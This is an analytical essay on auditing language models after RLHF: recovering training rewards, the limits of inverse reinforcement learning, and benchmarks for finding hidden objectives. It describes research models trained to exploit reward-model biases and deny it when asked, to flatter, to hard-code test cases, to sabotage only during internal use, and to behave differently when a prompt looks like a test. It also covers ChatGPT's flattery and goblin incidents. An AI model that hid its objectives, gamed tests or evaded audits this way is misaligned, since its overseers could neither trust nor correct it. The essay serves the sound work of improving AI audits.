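In 20 of 34 trials (59%), Obj-Disco found an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned. The one-go method never found one, and the filtering method did in 7 trials. The closest competitor, which selected from 15 phrases that a language model had proposed in advance, found one in 15 of the 34 trials, not significantly fewer than Obj-Disco. When prompts were chosen at random instead of by their errors, Obj-Disco's count fell to 11. The discovery prompt includes "Maximize harmful content" as an example of good phrasing,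 which may have steered the model towards such objectives. But the one-go method used nearly the same prompt, so this can't explain the whole difference between it and Obj-Disco.

A success rate of 59% per run is good enough for an auditor, who would run the method several times. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and a repair experiment comes closest to testing it. The researchers replaced a harmful objective in one list with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice", trained a new model on the revised list, and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of the new lists included a misaligned objective. However, the reward in this experiment was a list of harmless phrases, which should be easier to describe correctly than a learned reward model. Running the method on a learned reward model known to be safe would be a better test.

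### What the checkpoints add

Chen and colleagues argue that it is hard to separate what training reinforced from what the model already tended to do by comparing fixed snapshots. Suppose nine in ten of a model's notes contained "please" both before and after RLHF. Someone with only the aligned model might list politeness as something it learned from RLHF.

A copy of the base model is enough to avoid that mistake. Intermediate checkpoints can also show whether a change was steady and whether any behaviour appeared and later vanished. They can't show by themselves which changes the reward caused, because side effects also build up gradually. Obj-Disco identifies those changes with a regression on the known reward, and uses the checkpoints mainly to supply replies of varying quality. If the base model was always polite, neither the trend across checkpoints nor the regression would reveal a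 reward for politeness.

A version of Obj-Disco that used only the base model and the final model often had a lower Model-Fit, and its objectives tended to resemble one another. In the safety case study, it found misaligned behaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full method. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in the full method's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The count also depends on fine judgements about what is misaligned. The lists from the version with only two models include both "increase explicitness in addressing sensitive topics" and "decrease cautiousness and safety-oriented disclaimers", and at least one of these did not count as misaligned.

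The choice of starting checkpoint probably matters more than the number of intermediate checkpoints. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed a Llama 3 model's stances on topics such as abortion through post-training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations set most of these stances, and preference training with PPO, DPO or a related method changed them very little. An auditor who used the pretrained model as the base could therefore credit RLHF with opinions, format and style that came from fine-tuning on demonstrations.

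Obj-Disco needs training rewards to explain and replies from earlier in training to compare, so it cannot work from the final model alone. The paper acknowledges that this rules out closed models, and that storing many copies of a very large model may be impractical. If the base model is available, a recovered reward such as IR³'s could replace the training rewards, but the phrases would then describe the recovered reward, including its errors. The search might even devote some phrases to those errors, since it concentrates on replies that the current list explains badly.

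### Predicting the feedback from activations

Earlier researchers looked for the reward inside the aligned model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the feedback from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. They trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward was the sum of sentiment ratings for individual words, from −4 to +4, in the VADER lexicon.

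They then selected the five layers whose weights had changed most during RLHF and passed their activations through sparse autoencoders, as IR³ later did with its reward network. For each sentence, they made a positive, a neutral and a negative version, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". A probe, here a linear regression, learned to predict

$$+\lVert a^{+}-a^{0}\rVert\quad\text{or}\quad-\lVert a^{-}-a^{0}\rVert,$$

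where $a^+$, $a^0$ and $a^-$ are the activations at the positive, neutral and negative word. The researchers compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings:

| Model | Kendall's tau | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

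Only Pythia-160M's tau is statistically significant, and it corresponds to ordering about 55% of pairs correctly. The sign accuracies and taus are also hard to reconcile. If the test words were evenly split between positive and negative, Pythia-160M's sign accuracy alone would imply a tau of about 0.37. Perhaps the split was very uneven, or the researchers used different words for the two measures.

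The signs of the predictions are weak evidence about RLHF because they come from the researchers' labels. The activations determine only how far a prediction should be from zero. A language model that had never been through RLHF would also represent "great" and "awful" differently, so a probe could probably learn the signs from it too. The paper's baseline was an untrained probe with random weights, but a probe trained on the base model's activations would have been a better one.

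This problem also affects the paper's most impressive result. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train more models, some to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic, and used simpler probes that only had to tell positive feedback from negative. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate for every model. But the researchers swapped the labels for the toxic models, so the probes succeeded whichever kind of text counted as positive. Training probes with the original and swapped labels on the same model would show whether their accuracy depends on the feedback the model received.

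A more direct test switched off features that GPT-4 had classified as relevant to the training task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160M and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70M, but it stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125M. Switching off the same number of unrelated features would show how much of the drop was specific to the task-related ones.

Later work builds sparse features into the reward model or the training method. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes a reward from these features, so each has a visible weight and a verbal explanation. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) learns from preference data by steering a model's features directly, which exposes the features that the training uses.

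Other studies describe the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version without assuming a reward. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives an AI agent the tokens that the fine-tuned model promotes most, and the agent proposes what the fine-tuning was for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns differences in activations into text. For most of its test models, the method correctly named the secret word that the model had learned to hide. The paper leaves broader or unknown objectives to future work, and RLHF objectives are usually broader than a secret word.

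### How a description can mislead

A description of a reward also depends on the model that wrote it and the examples that model saw. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe 50 features of a Pythia-70M model trained to write positive film reviews. GPT-4 connected 21 of them with opinions or reviews of films, but it did the same for 13 of 50 features in the base model, before that training. The researchers doubt that the base model had that many features for film opinions and reviews. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for criticism in general from one for criticism of films.

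Labels can also make a feature sound better than the evidence supports. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* labels one positively weighted feature "Guidance and support". The passages listed for it include a sentence about storytelling and two friendly closing remarks, one of which offers to chat about different topics. The label "Chatbot closing remarks" would fit at least as well, and it would worry an auditor more.

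Correlated objectives are harder to deal with, because every phrase on the list may be accurate. Suppose the training reward for notes is half detail and half courtesy, both measured on scales with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. These three lists all fit well:

| List | Weights | Share of variation in reward explained |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.9 | 90% |
| Detail, courtesy | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% |
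| Thoughtfulness (the average of detail and courtesy) | 1.0 | 100% |

Detail has a weight of 0.9 in the first list because the weight also includes the effect of courtesy, which usually accompanies detail. Chen and colleagues recommend adding objectives until another one barely reduces the error. An auditor following that rule might well stop after the first objective, and the list would then not show that courtesy also raises the reward.

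Obj-Disco's results vary in this way. In the safety case study, one run divided most of the weight between specificity (0.35) and length (0.27), while another gave "specificity and detail" 0.78. The harmful objective had a weight of 0.08 in the first run. In the run that the researchers later repaired, "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions" had a weight of 0.52. The second phrase also mentions detail, which the reward favoured anyway, so the higher weight probably doesn't mean that the reward for discussing crime was six times as strong.

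This variation makes rewards difficult to compare. Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco three times on each of three reward models and concluded that the larger of two Skywork models encouraged refusals, while the smaller encouraged hedging and disclaimers. This difference would be useful to know when choosing a reward model, but three runs per model are not many for such a fine distinction, because the list can change considerably between runs on the same reward.

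A phrase can also mean different things to different models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises preference data as a list of written principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how well such lists determine a decision. Given the same principles, a language model judge and a majority vote over the individual principles agreed on only 73% of reply pairs. Two different language models applying the same principle agreed on which reply it favoured 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. They also found that lists with quite different content could reconstruct the preferences equally well.

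Obj-Disco's weights solve part of this problem by specifying how to combine the phrases. The meaning of each phrase still depends on GPT-4o-mini, which scores replies using a detailed rubric and example replies that a language model also wrote. An auditor who reads only "enhance clarity" does not see most of what the score measures. Publishing the rubric alongside the phrase would help.

The most direct way to check a description is to change the behaviour it names and see whether the reward changes as expected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for three reward models. A language model read two replies and named behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers then had these behaviours added to the lower-scoring reply and removed from the higher-scoring one, which should raise the first reward and lower the second if the explanation is right. GPT-4o's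 explanations predicted the reward model's preference for 75–79% of pairs but passed both tests only 35–38% of the time. Explanations from models trained on the outcomes of such tests passed both 38–48% of the time. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting of the replies, but predicting the reward well is evidently not enough to show that a description identifies what the reward responds to.

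Chen and colleagues mostly checked the design of the method and did not edit replies in this way. Replacing the linear regression with a more flexible model made little difference, and neither did showing GPT-4o-mini more prompts at a time. Asking for two candidate phrases instead of one improved the results. Retraining on the phrases tests the list as a whole, so a wrong phrase can go unnoticed if the others produce similar replies. Adding and removing each behaviour would test the phrases separately. This would need only a few hundred rewritten replies, because Obj-Disco already requires access to the training reward's scores.

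## Whether the recovered reward is what the model pursues

Suppose an auditor compares the note-writer with its base model and recovers a reward for civility that predicts the replies well. The auditor can conclude that the model pursues civility only if RLHF rewarded civility, the model came to pursue what RLHF rewarded, and it keeps doing so on prompts outside the audit. Most tests of recovered rewards give evidence only about what RLHF rewarded. Even Bou and colleagues, who want auditors to verify what models are trying to achieve, rely mainly on such tests.

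### Goals and errors

A man whose neighbour's dog barks proposes a talk when he writes in the morning and threatens the neighbour when he writes at night. Most people would say that he wants peace and loses his temper when he is tired. But other explanations fit his notes equally well:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Peace | Well in the morning, badly at night |
| Peace in the morning, a quarrel at night | Always picks the best note for his goal |
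| A quarrel in the morning, peace at night | Always picks the worst note for his goal |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the notes achieve |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a rule that maps a reward function to behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

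More evidence about behaviour does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the investigator knows the person's policy perfectly from the start, and the problem remains even if the investigator watches the person in many environments. When the investigator has the right planner, by contrast, observing the person in a second environment can remove some of the remaining ambiguities.

An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can lose a lot of reward. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant has to pick one of two notes without knowing which the man prefers. Picking the wrong one may lose 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst case.

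Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour probably would not identify the right one. An explanation here is a goal paired with a planner, and it is simpler if a shorter program can write out both. For any pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run the planner on the goal to obtain the behaviour, and a few more can turn that behaviour into a new explanation, for example by giving 1 point to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Explanations in which the agent never errs, always errs or wants nothing are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation needs extra information about which choices are mistakes, so a preference for short programs would probably count against it. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little code, so any sensible explanation is about as simple as one with the opposite goal.

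Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is complex, but they do not prove it. They point to how detailed human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted would have to specify the size of the mistake in each case.

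People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and an investigator has to supply them because they can't be learned from observation alone.

### A slightly wrong model of behaviour

An IRL method makes such an assumption through its choice of planner. Usually the assumption is either that the agent always acts optimally or that it prefers better actions according to one of the exponential rules. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that these assumptions are wrong in most applications, and they work out exactly which errors each one tolerates. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024),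 they analyze how far the inferred reward can end up from the true one when the observed policy changes slightly or when the planner's parameters, such as the discount rate, are wrong. They conclude that even mild errors of this kind can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

For a language model, one such parameter is the sampling temperature, which developers lower to make the model favour its likelier replies. In the one-step example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each note and rescales the results to add up to one. If the auditor doesn't know this and compares the observed frequencies with the base model, the recovered reward is

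$$\frac{2R(p,o)}{\beta}+\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(o|p)+\text{constant}.$$

The recovered reward doubles every true difference in reward and adds a bonus for notes that the base model already wrote often. Suppose $\beta=1$, the base model wrote a formal note twice as often as an informal one, and the informal note's true reward was 0.2 points higher. The auditor would score the formal note higher by $\ln 2-0.4$, or about 0.3 points, and get the preference backwards. The auditor could correct this by knowing only the sampling temperature, but a chat product may not disclose it.

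Recurring errors are a bigger problem than random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which repeated mistakes produced wrong results from methods that assume only random error. A recurring side effect of RLHF can distort an audit in the same way.

### What a known training procedure adds

An auditor of a language model has an advantage over Armstrong and Mindermann's investigator, because people designed the procedure that turned the reward into behaviour. If the developer ran PPO with a KL penalty, the auditor knows that it was meant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This rules out the explanations that RLHF rewarded threats and then picked the lowest-scoring notes, or that there was no reward. Knowing the procedure therefore settles most of what behaviour leaves open about the training reward, except for the prompt constants and the effects of unfinished training.

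We can infer much less about the model's own goal from the same knowledge. PPO was the planner that turned the training reward into a finished model. When that model writes a note, PPO is no longer running, and nobody designed the computation that picks the words. The computation might predict how the neighbour will react and choose the note most likely to keep the peace. It might predict what a rater would like. Or it might follow learned habits without weighing any outcomes. If all three produce the same probabilities, they also produce the same log-ratios.

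The smallest models in these studies, such as a 70-million-parameter model that continues a text for 20 tokens, probably have habits and little else. Saying that such a model "pursues low toxicity" then only describes its output. The difference between pursuing a reward and acting from habit matters for models that can plan, because a model that aims at a rater's approval may find ways to get it that no habit would produce.

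### What models learn from a reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns the reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this example of goal misgeneralisation, the agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it pursued a different goal from the one that training had rewarded.

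An IRL audit on the training levels could not have distinguished a reward for coins from a reward for reaching the right-hand end, because both rank every attempt in the same order. Knowing the training procedure would have made the audit worse, because an auditor who learned that the designers had rewarded coins would have chosen the coin reward, which is the correct training reward but gives the wrong prediction for the new levels.

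Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, argues that reward shapes a trained system without automatically becoming its goal. In PPO, the reward determines how the weights change, so if a note scores well, training strengthens whatever computation produced it. A note-writing model that earned its points with "please" may just have become more likely to write "please", without representing the classifier that awarded the points.

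If Turner is right, a recovered reward that matches the training reward perfectly, even in its faults, doesn't show that the model would look for new ways to exploit those faults. The model may have learned only the exploits it stumbled on. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that aims at something close to reward, and researchers have deliberately built one.

### A planted objective

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when this made the reply worse, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. It has three stages:

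1. The model reads synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. Further training teaches it to exploit these biases. The original study used demonstrations and reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO on pairs in which the preferred reply exploited more biases.
3. The model learns to deny its objective when someone questions it.

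Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and analysis of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. The result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but someone outside the company would usually be limited to sending prompts.

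The researchers kept five of the biases out of the second stage. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues removed every training example to which any of these five applied. DPO still made the model exploit them more often. If the model had learned a separate habit for each rewarded bias, its exploitation of the five excluded biases should not have changed much. A general objective of doing what reward models rate highly would explain the increase.

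This kind of generalisation could lead to a recovered reward that describes the model correctly but misdescribes the reward used in training. One of the held-out biases is a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish replies. If an investigator took the checkpoint from before DPO as the base model, the log-ratio for Spanish prompts would probably favour replies with colour words, although no training pair had rewarded them. In CoinRun, by contrast, a correct account of the training reward did not describe what the agent pursued. A good match with the training reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for describing what a model pursues.

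The held-out biases also suggest a better test for a recovered reward. An auditor could use it to predict how the model will reply to a kind of prompt that appeared in neither the RLHF data nor the fitting data, and then check the model's replies. A successful prediction would be stronger evidence than a one-point gain in pairwise accuracy on familiar prompts.

The replicated model's biases are hard to detect in conversation. Samuel Marks and colleagues found that when their model continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. In the replication, this rate fell to almost zero after the third stage of training. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in the network that was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population in brackets or recommending a film.

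### Tests of auditing methods

No published study seems to have given auditors an IRL method and asked them to find a planted objective. *LocusRL* (2026) lists IR³, the work of Bou and colleagues, and the hidden-objective audits as three separate approaches. Beigi and colleagues say that IRL has seen limited use for auditing models after RLHF.

*Diff Mining* comes closest. It runs the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it subtracts the base model's raw score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increase. It then counts which tokens come up most often. The difference in raw scores equals the token's log-ratio plus an amount that is the same for all tokens at that position, so the tokens it keeps are those with the highest log-ratio reward.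 The paper doesn't use that term, and the method fits no reward function.

On the replicated model, the most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". When the two models read Spanish or multilingual text, colour words also appeared. Several spellings of "AI" were near the top, which hints at the common theme. Finding these tokens did not require questioning the model, which denies its objective when asked.

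These tokens would be misleading if read as rewards, though. Reward models penalise a certain construction in Kotlin code, which gives the model no reason to write "Kotlin" more often. The token "JavaScript" relates to a bias against semicolons, but an auditor could not tell from the token that the bias concerns semicolons, or whether the model should use more or fewer of them. Tokens like these probably come from the first-stage documents, which mention the languages by name. The researchers could also match tokens against a list of biases that a real auditor would not have, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing in auditing games.

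A larger test bed has existed since early 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which makes 56 models. An AI agent investigates each model with one extra tool at a time and then submits ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any of the ten is right. These are the success rates for some of the tools:

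| Tool given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with another model generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with another model generating varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with another model generating varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

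None of the 13 set-ups recovers a reward or compares the model with its base model, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well IRL would do. It does show that turning evidence into a correct guess is hard. For the model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the test cases, sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. The agent would probably have the same trouble with the scores from a recovered reward.

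The results also depend heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. Because it allows ten guesses per model, the benchmark is a poor measure of false alarms, and a regulator would have little use for an auditor who reported nine nonexistent faults for every real one.

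A planted behaviour can also be too weak to serve as the right answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing an auditing method on them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the confidence interval for its increase over the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to start at 20 percentage points or higher. Only seven models passed, and the paper reports that its method worked on all of them. An audit that found nothing in the other six might have been correct.

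AuditBench would not be an ideal test for IRL either, since its models learned from examples rather than by maximising a reward. In a fairer test, researchers could plant an objective through RLHF and release the base model but keep the training reward secret. One group of auditors would get the recovered reward, and another would get only the replies used to fit it. If both groups identified the objective equally well, the recovered reward would have added nothing.

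### Different behaviour under test

One of the AuditBench behaviours is to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. An auditor who never claims to work there will see an ordinary model. A model could in principle distinguish tests from real use in the same way.

Suppose the note-writer could have either of two objectives. With the first, it always writes civil notes. With the second, it writes civil notes when the prompt looks like a test and otherwise writes whatever the user demands, including threats. If the auditor uses 1,000 prompts that all look like tests, each reply is equally probable under both objectives, so the replies are not evidence for one over the other. An auditor who was 95% confident in the first objective before the audit should still be 95% confident afterward, and more prompts of the same kind would not change that.

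A few realistic prompts may not be enough. If 10 of 1,000 prompts pass for real use and the model responds to a tenth of those with a threat, the 1,000 replies will contain about one threat. That reply would hardly change a reward fitted to all of them, and it would look like random error.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy it is to distinguish automated audits for reward hacking from real use. Audit conversations were judged more realistic than real ones in only 4.6% of comparisons. When they gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the figure rose to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This result is mildly reassuring about the models in that study, although the audits were still judged less realistic in about two-thirds of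 comparisons.

Researchers can also train such a difference into a model. In 2026 Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and ran a blind auditing game on them. The models sabotaged the company during internal use at Anthropic but generally not elsewhere. A reward recovered from their replies to ordinary users would most likely look harmless.

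The difference need not involve bad behaviour. *Diff Mining* describes a game in which auditors had to identify which two models out of five had been trained to underperform. They classified only one of the five correctly.

An auditor can read a reward from output probabilities without having the model reply, which is an advantage here that the studies of reward recovery don't mention. Given records of real conversations, the auditor can put a civil note and a threat separately after each one and compute both log-ratios. Because the conversations were real, nothing about them would look like a test. However, the auditor would need the developer's cooperation to get the records and both models' probabilities.

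### When the developer can inspect the reward

Developers do not have to infer the training reward of their own models, and OpenAI has published two accounts of tracing unwanted behaviour back to it. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the new version because it flattered users too much. A week later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part.

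Suppose flattery loses 1 point under the main signal and earns 2 from the thumbs data. If the developer halves the weight of the main signal and adds the thumbs data with a weight of 0.5, flattery earns 0.5 points in total. It earns the same total if the developer keeps the main signal at full weight and adds the thumbs data with a weight of 0.75. An outsider who recovered the total could tell that RLHF now favoured flattery. They would have to examine other features of the replies and know how each signal scores them to work out which weights had changed, whereas OpenAI could look at each signal separately.

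In the later case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures surprisingly often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other modes.

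According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found the cause by using its coding agent Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs that did not. One reward signal gave higher scores to answers with creatures than to otherwise similar answers without them. This simple comparison on one feature was possible because OpenAI had the training outputs and each signal's scores. OpenAI also started with a hypothesis, because somebody had already noticed the goblins.

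The habit then spread beyond the personality whose training had rewarded it. An auditor who recovered a reward from ChatGPT's default mode might have concluded that OpenAI had rewarded mentions of goblins in that mode. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the "Nerdy" personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The decision to filter the data suggests that text from earlier models may have passed the habit on to GPT-5.5. If so, even a perfect record of the rewards used for GPT-5.5 might not have explained why it mentioned goblins.

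### What an outside auditor can do

Most of the recovery methods don't apply directly to ChatGPT, because they need the base model's replies or, for Obj-Disco, the training reward's scores and earlier checkpoints. Users can't see the separate reward signals or download the model from before RLHF. The signals also keep changing, as OpenAI says in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that it is always experimenting with new ones and that "each one has its quirks".

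An outsider could still compare two versions of the same product. If both started from the same base model, used the same $\beta$ and reached their optimum, the base model's probabilities cancel:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o|p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o|p)}=\frac{R_{\text{new}}(p,o)-R_{\text{old}}(p,o)}{\beta}+\text{prompt constant}.$$

The first stage of IR³ estimates a log-ratio from samples alone, so in principle it could recover the change in the reward from replies collected through a chat window. In the flattery example, the total went from −1 to 0.5. With $\beta=1$, this made flattering replies about 4.5 times as likely relative to other replies. A few hundred replies from each version would probably be enough to detect that change.

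The April 2025 update would still have been hard to study this way. The accuracy of IR³ kept improving up to 50,000 pairs, and the update was online for only a few days, which left little time to collect that many. Someone would also have had to collect replies from the old version beforehand, without knowing they would be needed. The update included fresher data and changes to memory as well, and comparing replies would have mixed the effects of these changes into the recovered reward.

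A model may also be trained with several rewards, some of which apply only to one personality or one type of task. The recovered reward then has to depend on the prompt, and the auditor has to sample each setting separately. A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT responses would have included about 25 from the "Nerdy" personality. Hidden system prompts make it harder to know which settings exist.

Auditing by conversation doesn't need a base model, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals. But they had to be able to make the model continue raw text, write the user's turn or continue a reply from an opening they supplied. A chat product may allow none of these, and the agent that could only chat found the planted behaviour in about a third of its attempts.

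A developer could close part of this gap without releasing any weights by letting auditors submit pairs of replies and returning the score that each reward signal gives them. An auditor who suspected flattery could then submit two versions of the same answer, one with a compliment and one without, and see which signal gave the version with the compliment a higher score. Auditors would not need IRL to find out what training had rewarded. They would still have to test the model on prompts that its training had not covered to find out whether it had come to pursue what was rewarded.
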